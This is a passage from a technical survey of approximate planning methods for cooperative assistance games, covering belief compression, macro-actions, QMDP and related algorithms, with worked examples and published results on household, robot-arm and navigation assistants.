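ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · |Z| · V_max · ε_T / (1 − γ)

where |Z| is the number of observations and V_max is the largest value in the compressed problem. The chosen policy can fall short of the optimum by at most twice this amount. With γ = 0.95, four observations and V_max = 20, a transition error of just 0.001 adds about 1.5 to the bound. Poupart regards the bound as a gross overestimate and uses it mainly to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error.

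Because the compression is linear, values in the compressed problem are still α-vectors, and point-based backups work on them. *VDCBPI* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2004) combined compression with a search over limited-memory policies and handled network problems with up to 33 million states. On the small problems in the table, compression saved no time because computing F took too long. Compression also failed on four robot-maze problems, where there was no lossless compression and the lossy ones were numerically unstable.

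### Which reward parameters can share an entry

Two candidates can share an entry if their rows of F are identical. When the human's policy is fixed, the rows are identical if both candidates give the same rewards and lead her to behave the same way in every world state.

An assistant that knows its prior can also merge candidates with different rewards, as long as the human behaves identically under all of them. Her actions then never change their relative odds, so the planner can replace the group with its average reward under the prior. For example, the human may make two staples, a staple and a paperclip, or two paperclips, depending on which third of the interval contains θ. If she keeps to that policy, the infinitely many values of θ reduce to three candidates, 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, with no loss however many items she makes. Value-directed compression does not merge the values of θ in this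 way because it preserves values at every belief, including those the assistant can never reach from its prior.

The groups depend on the human's policy. In the office-supply game, for example, a human who wants to inform the assistant makes one of each item over a wider range of θ than an expert acting alone. A planner that is still computing the human's policy therefore can't fix the groups in advance. In the coordinator's POMDP, for any two candidates, some decision rule has the human act differently under each, so a method that preserves the value of every policy can't merge any of them. If two candidates have exactly the same rewards and the human is rational, merging them beforehand is still safe, because some optimal policy has her act the same way under both.

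Merging candidate values of θ is safe only if they have the same best action at every belief the assistant may reach, including beliefs that mix them with other candidates. For example, making 90 staples is best at both θ = 0 and θ = 0.4 if the assistant knows θ, but merging the two can still reduce the reward. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1. The mean is 0.7, so making 90 paperclips is worth 63 on average. A planner that has merged 0.4 with 0 and treats both as 0 computes a mean of 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which loses 13.

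A merge also applies only to the tasks for which the planner computed it. Suppose a person wants soup and likes it either mild or hot, but the kitchen has no chilli. The two candidate reward functions then give the same rewards, and if she also behaves the same under both, merging them is harmless. If somebody later buys chilli, the assistant can separate them again using the original prior, because it has seen no evidence about which is right.

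It cannot do this if the compression discarded evidence. Five observations that are each twice as likely if she likes hot food would raise the probability of "hot" from 0.5 to 0.97. If a lossy compression ignored them because they hardly affected reward in the old kitchen, the assistant would still be at 0.5 in the new one. A compression that drops a candidate reward entirely may lose the true one, as a later section explains.

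### Exponential-family PCA

Roy and colleagues compress beliefs by looking for patterns in the ones a planner encounters. The standard tool for this is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the flat surface closest to a set of data points. But PCA is poorly suited to beliefs. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that the beliefs arising in a POMDP rarely lie near such a surface, and PCA can reconstruct a belief with negative probabilities.

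Exponential-family PCA fits a curved surface instead:

b(s) ≈ exp( Σ U(s, k) · b̃(k) )

The sum runs over a small number of components k. The matrix U is the same for all beliefs, and the short list b̃ represents a single belief. The exponential keeps every entry positive. The method chooses U and the lists b̃ to minimise a version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It alternates between improving U and improving the lists, since each is easy to improve when the other is fixed.

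In each test, Roy and colleagues collected 500 beliefs by running a simple hand-written controller. In the maze with two corridors, the beliefs over 200 states varied in only three ways: the robot's likely position, how certain it was of that position, and which corridor it was probably in. Ordinary PCA needed 10 to 15 components to represent them, while the exponential version needed four. In two simulated buildings, with about 800 and 2,000 states, five or six components were enough.

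The curved surface has a price. The best value is no longer a convex function of the compressed belief, so α-vectors and point-based backups don't apply. Roy and colleagues put a grid over the compressed space and build an MDP on it:

1. Reconstruct the full belief at a grid point.
2. Update it by Bayes' rule for each action and observation.
3. Compress the result and move it to a nearby grid point.
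4. Run ordinary value iteration on the transitions between grid points.

With this method, a robot searching for a randomly wandering person took little longer than one that could see the person all along. The controller based on ordinary PCA did about six times worse. These problems all concern location, where a belief is usually concentrated in one or two patches on a map, but beliefs about reward parameters need not have this structure.

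CIRL games do have a property that suits the exponential form. Because θ never changes, each update multiplies the belief by a likelihood, and the logarithm of the belief is a sum. If the human faces the same choice repeatedly and has taken each action a a total of n(a) times, then

log b(θ) = log b₀(θ) + Σ n(a) · log πᴴ(a | θ) − constant

where b₀ is the prior and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With four actions, four counts describe the belief exactly, whether there are ten candidates or a thousand. If her policy depends on the world state, the assistant needs separate counts for each state in which she has acted, and the list can grow long unless many of the likelihoods are similar. A deterministic human is awkward in a different way. She rules candidates out entirely, while an exponential can only make their probabilities very small.

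A compressed belief can closely match the original and still lead to bad decisions. Poupart and Boutilier argue in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* that KL divergence is not necessarily the right measure of how well an approximate belief supports decisions. Suppose an action yields a reward of 1, or a reward of −200 if the human has a rare preference. If the rare preference has probability 0.01, the action is worth about −1 and the assistant should not take it. If compression changes the probability to 0.001, the action appears to be worth about 0.8. The KL divergence between the two beliefs is only 0.014, which is below the average of 0.02 that Roy and colleagues consider a good reconstruction in one of the buildings.

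### Factored and particle beliefs

When θ consists of several separate preferences, a planner can store a factored belief, with one distribution for each preference. For ten yes-or-no preferences, this takes ten probabilities instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations. The factored belief is exact as long as the preferences are independent under the joint belief, but updating on the human's actions tends to make them dependent.

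Suppose a person may dislike nuts, mushrooms, both or neither, each with probability 1/4, and she turns down a dish containing both. The correct belief then gives probability 1/3 to each of the three remaining combinations. A factored belief stores only that she dislikes each ingredient with probability 2/3, which implies a 1/9 chance that she likes both. If she then happily eats a dish with nuts, she must dislike mushrooms. The factored belief still gives this a probability of 2/3, because it doesn't store the correlation between the two dislikes.

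Boyen and Koller proposed removing such connections after every update. As Poupart recounts, they proved that the resulting error stays bounded when changes in the hidden state quickly make old information irrelevant. In a CIRL game, old information about θ never becomes irrelevant, so this guarantee doesn't help.

A particle belief is a weighted sample of candidate values of θ. The planner draws the candidates from the prior and, after each human action, multiplies each candidate's weight by the likelihood of that action under that candidate. The amount of computation depends on the size of the sample rather than the size of Θ. But if there are 1,024 equally likely candidates, a sample of 100 contains the true one only about 9% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes roughly 3,000 draws. A robot tracking its own position can recover from a poor sample because its particles move as it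 does. In this setting θ is fixed, so an assistant has to generate new candidates deliberately. A sample without the true θ may still contain one close enough to produce good plans, particularly if the reward varies smoothly with θ. AssistanceZero avoids storing an explicit belief by training a neural network to predict the human's goal.

### Letting the planner choose what to remember

The designer of each of these methods decides how to compress the belief before planning starts. MacDermed and Isbell, in *Point Based Value Iteration with Optimal Belief Compression for Dec-POMDPs*, make the compression part of the problem that the planner solves. Each agent may hold only a fixed number of memory labels, which have no meaning in advance. Every time step has two phases:

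1. The agents act and receive observations as usual. Each agent now has its old label and a new observation.
2. Each agent chooses its next label based on that pair. If two different pairs lead to the same label, the agent can no longer tell them apart.

The second phase earns no reward and doesn't affect the world. The discount factor becomes √γ per phase, so that a full step is still discounted by γ. The planner chooses labels as it chooses actions, by their effect on expected reward, so it merges two histories only when its estimate of expected reward favors merging them. In the office-supply game, three labels would be enough however many values θ could take, because the assistant can make only three things.

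Limiting the labels turns the Dec-POMDP into a POMDP like the coordinator's, with decision rules that map each agent's labels to actions. There are again exponentially many rules, so MacDermed and Isbell modify the point-based solver Perseus, replacing its search over actions with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. They call the compression optimal because the planner chooses the merges, but they indicate in a poster on the method that merging can still lose information. The later conversion to a POMDP loses no information.

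With at most three labels per agent, the algorithm matched the best known result on one of six standard Dec-POMDP problems and beat it on the other five. On Dec-Tiger, a two-agent version of the tiger problem, the value rose from −20 with one label to 4.6 with two and 13.4 with three, and adding more labels did not improve it. On a box-pushing problem, the algorithm used two labels to raise the best known value from about 150 to 224.

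These six problems are not CIRL games, and neither are the ones that Poupart and Roy and colleagues used. In a CIRL game, only the assistant's memory would need a limit, because a human with fewer labels than candidates could forget what she wants. The human would also have to know how the assistant assigns its labels in order to predict what it will do.

The size of the state space is the method's main bottleneck, because each state has to include every agent's label and latest observation. With |S| world states, n agents, and |O| observations and t labels per agent, there are |S| · (|O| + 1)ⁿ · tⁿ states. Box pushing has 100 world states, two agents and five observations, so three labels produce 32,400 states. A larger Mars rover problem did not fit in 8 GB of memory. In a CIRL game, the number of reward parameters would multiply this total, because the planner's state would still have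 to include θ.

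## Macro-actions

A planner with a compressed belief still has to make a decision at every time step. Macro-actions reduce the number of decisions by grouping several primitive actions into a fixed routine, such as fetching a plate from the cupboard, which the planner treats as one choice. With four-step routines, a planner that looks twelve steps ahead makes three decisions instead of twelve. However, an assistant in the middle of a routine may not respond to what the human does.

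No published work appears to have tested macro-actions in an actual CIRL game, where the human responds to the assistant's plan. The evidence on them comes from robot navigation, driving and household simulators.

### Definition and value update

A macro-action has three parts, as Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026) define it in *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*:

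- a start condition, which is the set of states in which the routine may begin;
- an internal policy, which picks each primitive action;
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the routine ends after each step.

An open-loop routine is a fixed list of actions, such as "move north four times". A closed-loop routine can react to observations, as in "move north until you reach the wall".

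The value of starting routine m at belief b is

Q(b, m) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k V(b′) ]

Here k is the number of steps the routine takes, which may be random, and b′ is the belief when it ends. The exponent k makes the comparison between long and short routines fair. If γ = 0.95 and a four-step routine leads to a situation worth 1, the routine is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A planner that discounted only once would value it at 0.95, the same as a routine that reached the same situation in one step.

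While the routine runs, the assistant can keep updating its belief after each of the human's actions. It therefore loses no evidence, but it can't use that evidence to choose a new plan until the routine ends.

### Counting the branches

Suppose the assistant and the human have four actions each, and the planner looks twelve steps ahead. Each step has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of actions, so the search tree has 16¹² branches, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. If the assistant instead chooses among three routines that each last four steps, it makes three decisions and has 3³ = 27 possible sequences of routines. The human still acts at every step and has 4¹² possible sequences of actions, so the tree has 27 × 4¹² branches, or about 4.5 × 10⁸.

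He, Brunskill and Roy (2014) point out in *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* that this happens in any POMDP, because macro-actions reduce the number of action sequences but not the number of observation sequences (here, sequences of human actions).

The planner can reduce branching by summarising what the human does during each routine. If it sorts her 4⁴ = 256 possible four-step sequences into five classes, only (3 × 5)³ = 3,375 branches remain. In a longer version of the cooking game, the classes could be the number of tomatoes she adds, from zero to four. The count loses no information about the recipe if she faces the same choice at every step and only the probability of a tomato depends on what she wants. It can still lose information about the world state because it doesn't record which other ingredients she added.

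Sampling also limits branching. He et al. draw a fixed number of possible beliefs after each routine, so the tree no longer grows with the number of observation sequences. Their fastest version relies on Gaussian beliefs over continuous quantities such as position, whereas a belief over a handful of recipes is discrete.

### Fewer beliefs and longer backups

Theocharous and Kaelbling (2003), in *Approximate Planning in POMDPs with Macro-Actions*, tested how much of the belief space a robot needs to consider when it plans with routines. Their algorithm stores values at points on a grid of beliefs, but adds a point only when the simulated robot comes near it:

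1. Find the grid point closest to the current belief and add it to the table if it is missing.
2. Choose the routine with the highest estimated value, or occasionally a random one.
3. Simulate the routine several times from the grid point, updating the belief after every primitive action, until the routine stops.
4. Average the discounted rewards plus γ^k times the estimated value of the final belief, and move the stored value towards this average.
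5. Run the routine from the actual belief and return to step 1.

The test was a building with 1,068 combinations of position and direction. The robot began with no idea where it was, could sense only walls and openings on its four sides, and had to reach a junction. Its one macro-action was to drive to the end of the corridor. At the finest resolution in the main experiment, a full grid would have had about 54 billion points. The planner used about 3,500 with primitive actions alone and about 1,000 with the macro-action added. As the grid became finer, the planner with the macro-action reached the goal more often, while the planner without it did worse because it had too many points to learn about.

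The routine also passed values back over longer distances. If a reward is twenty steps away, a planner with primitive actions needs at least twenty successive backups before the reward affects the first decision, while a planner with a routine that covers all twenty steps needs only one. In most runs, Theocharous and Kaelbling sped up learning with extra rewards computed from a fully observable version of the problem. Without these rewards, the planner with primitive actions failed completely, while the one with the routine still worked, though less well.

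Driving down the corridor was also a good way to gather information. In one simulated test, the robot could not tell which of two junctions it had reached. It kept turning left and right when it used a planner that assumed this uncertainty was about to disappear. With the macro-action planner, it drove to the end of the corridor, recognised the next junction and went on to the goal.

This method works especially well in corridors because the robot has little to decide partway along one. An assistant, however, may see the human do something informative at any moment, so a macro-action may skip beliefs at which the assistant should have switched to a different action.

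### Larger problems

*Monte Carlo Value Iteration with Macro-Actions* (Lim, Hsu and Lee, 2011) handles problems with too many states for α-vectors. The planner stores a policy as a graph in which each node specifies a macro-action and each outgoing edge leads to the next node after a particular observation. To add a node for a belief, the planner simulates every macro-action many times from states drawn from that belief. It tries each existing node as a continuation and keeps the best one for each observation. This requires only a simulator, not explicit probabilities for each macro-action's outcomes.

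In one test, two robots hunted twelve escaped crocodiles on a grid, a problem with about 3 × 10³¹ states. The planner with macro-actions scored 17.0 after two minutes. The same method with primitive actions scored 13.1 in that time and 16.4 when it ran a hundred times longer. Each macro-action returned only its last observation, much as an assistant might summarise the human's behaviour, so the planner did well despite discarding information.

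In another test, a drone relayed messages between four rescue vehicles. Planning with macro-actions scored −324, and planning without them scored −1,233. A simple hand-written rule that used the same macro-actions to visit whichever vehicle had waited longest scored −422. Most of the improvement therefore came from having good macro-actions, and only a little from planning which to use next.

Like standard PBVI, this planner picks a continuation for each observation separately, so it suits a human whose policy is fixed. If the human responds to the plan, routines make it much harder to choose the continuations together, unless the planner summarises her behaviour. With three routines, ten stored plans and 256 possible human sequences per routine, there are 3 × 10²⁵⁶ combinations. Grouping those sequences into five classes reduces this to 300,000, but the human then has to know the classes,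 as with memory labels.

### Learned routines

Designers wrote most of these routines by hand. *MAGIC* (Lee, Cai and Hsu, 2020) trains a neural network to propose a small set of routines for the robot's current belief and surroundings. A search algorithm then plans with that set and estimates the robot's expected reward. A second network learns to predict this estimate, and training adjusts the first network to propose sets with higher predicted values. The table gives the average total reward in simulation on three tasks.

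| Task | Learned routines | Hand-made routines | Primitive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a goal in the dark | 54.1 | −30.9 | −96.1 |
| Driving through a crowded junction | 58.6 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| Pushing a puck to a target | 87.9 | 34.0 | 53.0 |

Handmade macro-actions helped greatly in the dark navigation task, where the robot had to make a long detour to a lit area to find out where it was. They made no clear difference in the traffic task, and they did worse than primitive actions in the puck-pushing task, where the puck slides off the robot if the robot pushes at the wrong angle. Macro-actions therefore do not always improve planning, and a poor set can lose more reward than the deeper search gains.

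The driving task is the closest of these to assistance because the robot has to infer where other drivers intend to go. When Lee and colleagues trained a single set of routines for every situation, the driving score fell from 58.6 to 15.9, about the same as the score with hand-made routines. A household assistant may likewise need different routines for different beliefs about what the person wants. Training took from about 25 minutes to three and a half hours per task and required a simulator of the whole problem, which for an assistant would include a model of the human.

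### Corrections in the middle of a routine

A robot in a corridor loses little by finishing its routine, but an assistant that finishes its routine may be doing the wrong thing while the human is trying to stop it. Suppose four steps remain before a meal, and the assistant could spend them chopping tomatoes. Each step of chopping is worth 1 if the human wants soup and −1 if she wants a sandwich, since the tomatoes would then be wasted. Her first action will reveal which she wants. Let p be the probability the assistant assigns to her wanting soup.

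- A fixed four-step routine is worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4.
- Waiting for one step, then chopping only if she wants soup, is worth 3p.
- A routine that stops if her first action reveals a sandwich is worth 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1.

| Probability of soup | Fixed routine | Wait, then decide | Routine that can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

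The fixed routine is better than waiting only when p is above 0.8, while the routine that can stop is better whenever p is above 0.5. An assistant that can't respond to corrections should therefore require a higher p before it starts.

Shorter routines let the assistant respond to a correction sooner but require more planning. If a correction is equally likely to come at any step of a routine of length L, the assistant continues the routine for another (L − 1)/2 steps on average. The next table shows this tradeoff for three routines, a twelve-step horizon and a planner that records only how many tomatoes the human adds during each routine.

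| Steps per routine | Branches | Average steps after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 531,441 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20,736 | 1 |
| 4 | 3,375 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 441 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 39 | 5.5 |

He and colleagues avoid the delay by planning with whole routines but executing only the first primitive action, then planning again. They argue that this does at least as well as running the whole routine, but that holds only if the planner can still choose the rest of the interrupted routine. If the routine is "open the cupboard, take a plate" and no routine begins with taking a plate, the assistant may open the cupboard and then have no way to take one.

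Replanning also leaves the assistant too cautious, because the planner still values each routine as if the assistant had to finish it. In the chopping example with p = 0.7, the planner values the fixed routine at 1.6 and waiting at 2.1, so the assistant waits. It would have earned 2.5 on average by starting to chop and stopping if necessary.

A planner that builds the stopping rule into the routine computes these values correctly, but stopping at every surprise would interrupt the routine too often. Suppose the noisy human from the first section chooses between a tomato and bread at each of four steps. As before, she chooses a tomato with probability 0.7 if she wants soup and 0.1 if she wants a sandwich. If the assistant stops its soup routine at the first slice of bread, it stops 76% of the time when she wants soup. If it waits until the odds on soup have fallen by a factor of nine, it stops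 9% of the time when she wants soup and 81% of the time when she wants a sandwich. A missed correction loses reward, while an unnecessary stop only uses extra computation if the assistant can resume the routine.

A routine that stops when the belief crosses a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, depends on the belief itself. Lim and colleagues show that the value function may then be discontinuous in the belief, so α-vectors can no longer represent it. A routine may still depend on anything the assistant has seen since the routine began. The rule about a ninefold fall in the odds is therefore allowed, because it depends only on the human's actions during the routine and not on the initial belief.

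The same paper compares fixed-length routines with ones that stop on new information, using an underwater navigation task. The vehicle didn't know its position and could learn it only from beacons along two edges of the map. An online planner whose routines moved in one direction for a fixed number of steps scored 697. Another, whose routines continued until the vehicle detected a beacon or reached its destination, scored 746. The planners also differed in other ways, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

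*Belief-Dependent Macro-Action Discovery in POMDPs Using the Value of Information* (Flaspohler et al., 2020) presents a planner that estimates how much an observation would improve its plan and commits to a sequence of actions only when that improvement is small. The paper proves a limit on how much reward this can lose. An assistant that planned this way would commit to longer routines when the human's next few actions were less likely to change its plan.

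Lin and colleagues study explicit instructions that interrupt a team of simulated robots. Each instruction changes the reward, and ordinary learning mixes up the values of different instructions. In a cooking game, the robots lost 50 points if they used the left cutting board while an instruction forbade it. They learned to avoid the board even when no instruction was active, and scored 4 on the normal task, compared with 152 for robots trained without instructions. Computing the value before an interruption as if the old instruction had continued raised the score to 122, and the robots followed 99% of instructions.

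The same remedy would be a mistake in a CIRL game, where a correction gives the assistant evidence about a fixed θ and leaves the reward unchanged. The value of a routine should therefore account for what the assistant will do after a correction. Otherwise, the assistant would have no reason to give the human a chance to correct it.

### A household helper

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built an assistant that replans at every step while it pursues longer subgoals. It watches a person do a household task in a simulated home, infers her goal and helps her finish sooner. The home is visible to both, and only the goal is hidden, as in an assistance POMDP. The helper works as follows:

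1. A neural network compares the initial state of the home with the current one and proposes 20 possible goals.
2. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps.
3. When she acts, the helper drops every goal whose predicted plan doesn't include that action. If none is left, or the 15 steps are over, it draws 20 new ones.
4. The helper scores possible subgoals, such as putting a plate on the kitchen table, and plans how to achieve the best one.
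5. It executes the first action of that plan and returns to step 3.

The main weakness of a particle belief is that its sample of goals may not include the true one. Drawing new goals lets the helper recover when this happens. But the network takes only two snapshots of the home as input, so each new draw discards some of the evidence from the person's earlier actions.

With the weights used in the experiments, the score of a subgoal e is

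V(e) = p(e) · max(nᴴ − nᴿ, 0) − nᴿ − w · D(e)

Here p(e) is the share of the sampled goals and predicted plans in which e appears, and nᴴ and nᴿ are the numbers of steps the person and the helper would need to achieve e. D(e) measures how much further e would take the home from its initial state, and w is a weight. The last term encourages the helper to put back things that nobody needs.

Suppose the helper is 90% sure that the person needs a plate but can't tell which of two tables she is setting. Handing her the plate would take the helper 6 steps, and fetching it herself would take her 20, so the score is 0.9 × (20 − 6) − 6 = 6.6 before the last term. Putting the plate on one of the tables would take the helper 10 steps and the person 30, but the probability that she needs it on that table is only 0.45, so the score is 0.45 × (30 − 10) − 10 = −1. If both options change the home equally,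 the helper hands her the plate, which helps whichever table she is setting. Puig and colleagues observed the same behaviour in their simulations.

Leaving an object in its original place scores 0, so the helper stays idle until some subgoal scores above 0. In one episode, the helper did nothing until the person picked up a fork at step 8, and then it went to get a plate. The score doesn't include the value of what the helper might learn by waiting. NOPA is fast partly because it leaves out this part of the assistance POMDP.

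Puig and colleagues tested NOPA on 100 episodes in two apartments that were not in its training data. There were 661 possible goals across five kinds of task, including setting a table and stocking a fridge. They measured speedup, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number she needs with help, minus one. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 1.29, which means the person needed a little under half as many steps as she did alone. NOPA had a higher speedup than every other helper that had to infer the goal. Its advantage over a helper that acted on the single most likely goal was larger when the network was trained on 300 episodes than when it was trained on 6,000.

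The main competing helpers also planned hierarchically, so these results are better evidence for the benefit of allowing for uncertainty than for the benefit of macro-actions. One of them inferred goals the same way as NOPA, made a plan for each goal and took the most common first action. It did worse than NOPA, which suggests that looking for subgoals shared by many possible goals works better than choosing the most common first action.

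In most of the tests, a planning program pursuing its own goal took the place of the person. Puig and colleagues also ran 40 trials with ten human participants, and the ranking of the helpers stayed the same. NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between people and the program, but the comparison used only ten episodes and could easily have missed a real difference.

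## Planning as if the reward will soon be known

Like NOPA, the QMDP method avoids planning for what the assistant might learn. It assumes that the assistant will know θ for certain after the next step, whatever the assistant does now. The planner can therefore ignore future beliefs, solve one ordinary MDP for each candidate θ, and average the results. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed QMDP in 1995 for POMDPs in general.

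### The QMDP rule

For each θ, let Q_θ(s, aᴿ) be the value of taking action aᴿ in state s and then acting optimally for that θ, with the human's policy fixed. The QMDP value of the action at belief b is

Q(b, aᴿ) = Σ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, aᴿ)

The assistant takes the action with the highest value. With ten recipes and four assistant actions, the planner stores 40 numbers per world state, however many beliefs the assistant might reach. These values can be too high, by different amounts for different actions, but they are never too low, because for each θ an assistant that knows θ does at least as well as one following a conditional plan.

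Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals. The assistant can end the game by acting on one of them, for a reward of 1 if that goal is hers and −1 if it isn't. It can also wait, or ask her and get a truthful answer, for a reward of −0.1. She reveals nothing about her goal unless asked, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

| Action now | QMDP value | True value if the assistant then plays optimally |
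|---|---|---|
| Act on one goal | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Wait | 0.95 | 0.81 |

QMDP overvalues waiting because it assumes that the assistant will learn the reward without doing anything to find out. The assistant therefore waits. Its belief is the same at the next step, so it keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. Theocharous and Kaelbling's simulated robot, which kept turning left and right at a junction, had the same problem.

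Waiting would be the right choice if the person revealed her goal often enough through her own behaviour. If she reveals it with probability 0.5 at each step, waiting until she does is worth about 0.90, which is more than asking. If the probability is 0.1, waiting is worth only 0.66. Waiting and asking are worth the same when the probability is about 0.30.

Planning with the average reward makes the opposite mistake of assuming that the assistant will never learn anything more, so it values waiting at 0 and asking at −0.1. Neither method would ever give up reward to get information, because the first assumes that the information will arrive anyway and the second gives it no value.

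### Shared control of a robot arm

QMDP works best when evidence arrives continuously, as it does when a person steers a robot arm with joysticks and the robot adds its own movements. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) built such a system in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*. The robot has to infer which object the user wants to grasp. It models her as roughly Boltzmann-rational and assumes she steers as if the robot were not helping.

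Most earlier systems predicted which object the user most likely wanted and gave more help as their confidence grew, so they did little while several objects were plausible. A QMDP robot can start helping at once if some movement brings it closer to all of them. If two objects lie ahead, it moves forward, and it holds back only when it is directly between them. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues add in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) that a confident prediction may be impossible until the user has almost finished.

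The 2015 system computed Q_θ as though the user were about to let go of the joystick and leave the rest to the robot. This assumption is unrealistic, but it makes the values easy to compute and prevents errors in the user model from affecting them. A penalty for departing from the user's joystick command stopped the robot from taking over.

Ten people with experience in robotics used the QMDP system and an older one to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with QMDP (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021). They still tended to prefer the older system, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (older system) to 7 (QMDP), but the preference was not statistically significant. One user said that QMDP was a little faster but seemed to have a mind of its own.

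Some users who liked QMDP let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its direction. This breaks the assumption that users steer as if they were acting alone. The robot's belief doesn't change when it receives no input, so it learns nothing from a user who keeps still because the robot is already going the right way. Javdani and colleagues suggest that future work treat the problem as a game between the user and the robot.

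### CLIPS and the alternative of picking one goal

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses QMDP in an assistant that also takes spoken or written instructions. The system, CLIPS, assumes that the human makes a plan for both players, carries out her own part and describes some of the plan. CLIPS computes such a plan for each possible goal, and a language model estimates how likely she would be to use her actual words to describe it. CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with the likelihood of her actions.

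CLIPS does not treat the assistant's own actions as evidence about the human's goal. If it did, an assistant that had been standing still might conclude that the human has a goal she can reach without help.

In one set of test puzzles, the human wants one of four gems, most of them behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors. In one puzzle, she asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The first is on the quickest route to the blue gem, which is the more likely goal, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. The second gives access to both gems. QMDP chooses the second door because opening the first would lead to a much worse outcome if she wanted the green gem.

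Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with an assistant that draws one goal at random from the same belief and follows the best plan for it. In the puzzle with two red doors, that assistant opened the riskier door 66% of the time. The table gives the averages over 30 gem puzzles and 25 household tasks.

| Task | Method | Share of its choices that were correct | Share of correct choices it made | Relative plan length |
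|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems | QMDP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gems | One sampled goal | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Household | QMDP | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household | One sampled goal | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.22 |

Sampling did better in the one gem puzzle where CLIPS had inferred the wrong goal. QMDP confidently took the wrong actions, while the sampled goal was sometimes right.

In these tests, the assistant stopped updating its belief once it began to help, but later evidence can matter a lot. In the gem puzzles, a variant that ignored instructions and relied only on the human's actions made 43% of its choices correctly when it stopped updating and 88% when it continued. The human in all of these runs was a program, and no task had more than twelve possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant facing more uncertainty should ask questions, and that it would need to plan over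 beliefs to decide when to ask them.

### When short-sighted help is nearly optimal

QMDP has no general guarantee, but Fern and Tadepalli prove one for a related short-sighted policy in the helper-action MDPs described earlier. One example of these MDPs is a computer that suggests which folder a user should open next. The assistant earns a reward of 1 for each suggestion that is acceptable for the user's goal and 0 for any other. A suggestion does not change the world, and if the user rejects it, she takes an acceptable action of her own.

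The short-sighted policy tracks the goals that her behaviour has not yet ruled out. For each action, it adds up the prior probabilities of the remaining goals for which that action is acceptable, then offers the action with the highest total. An assistant that knew her goal would earn 1 at every step, so the policy's regret is the number of offers she rejects.

The expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior over goals, measured in bits. The proof shows that every rejection at least halves the probability on the list:

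1. Suppose she rejects the offer and does something else. The goals that remain are ones for which the offer was unacceptable and her own action was acceptable.
2. These goals cannot have more prior probability than the ones for which the offer was acceptable, or the assistant would have offered her action instead.
3. The two groups do not overlap, so the remaining goals have at most half of the probability that was on the list before.
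4. After n rejections, the list has a total prior probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Her true goal g is still on it, so n is at most log₂(1/b₀(g)), where b₀ is the prior. Averaging this over all goals gives the entropy.

With eight equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most three bad suggestions, whether the task takes ten steps or a thousand. If one folder has probability 0.9 and the other seven share the rest, the expected number is at most 0.75. The bound is within a factor of two of the best possible. When the eight goals are the leaves of a binary tree and the human chooses left or right at each of three levels, any assistant makes 1.5 bad suggestions on average.

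This guarantee is consistent with the PSPACE-completeness of helper-action MDPs because it requires only a policy that loses little compared with the best one. The hard hidden-goal problems in Fern and Tadepalli's proof are also unusual, since the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

The conditions are strict, however. A bad offer must carry no penalty beyond the missed reward, and the human must respond to it in a way that rules out goals. The waiting example does not meet these conditions, because a wrong action loses 1 and ends the game, and doing nothing produces no evidence. The human must also never take an action that is unacceptable for her goal. If she does so even once, the assistant may permanently rule out her true goal. The assistant does not need a correct prior, though, because a variant of the policy keeps regret logarithmic in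 the number of goals even when the assistant does not know how likely each goal is.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, develops the approach for hidden-goal problems more generally. They found that more sophisticated versions of the short-sighted policy substantially reduced the user's effort with only modest computation, both in two game-like environments with human participants and in a test of folder navigation on a computer.

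### When the human announces the reward later

Between learning everything at the next step and learning nothing at all, there is the case where the human states the reward at some unknown later time. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, call this a delayed-specification game. The assistant has no way to learn about θ before the announcement, and nothing it does affects when the announcement comes. If that happens at step t, its expected total reward is

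E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ V̄(sₜ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps before t. R̄(s) is the average reward in state s over the candidates for θ, and V̄(s) is the average of what the assistant could earn from s onwards once it knew θ. The first term favours states that are good on average, and the second favours states from which the assistant can still pursue many different goals.

If the human has the same probability p of making the announcement at every step, the assistant's best policy before it comes solves an ordinary MDP with reward

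R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

and discount factor (1 − p)γ. As p approaches 1, this becomes the QMDP rule. As p approaches 0, it becomes planning with the average reward. The planner can therefore handle everything in between without tracking beliefs.

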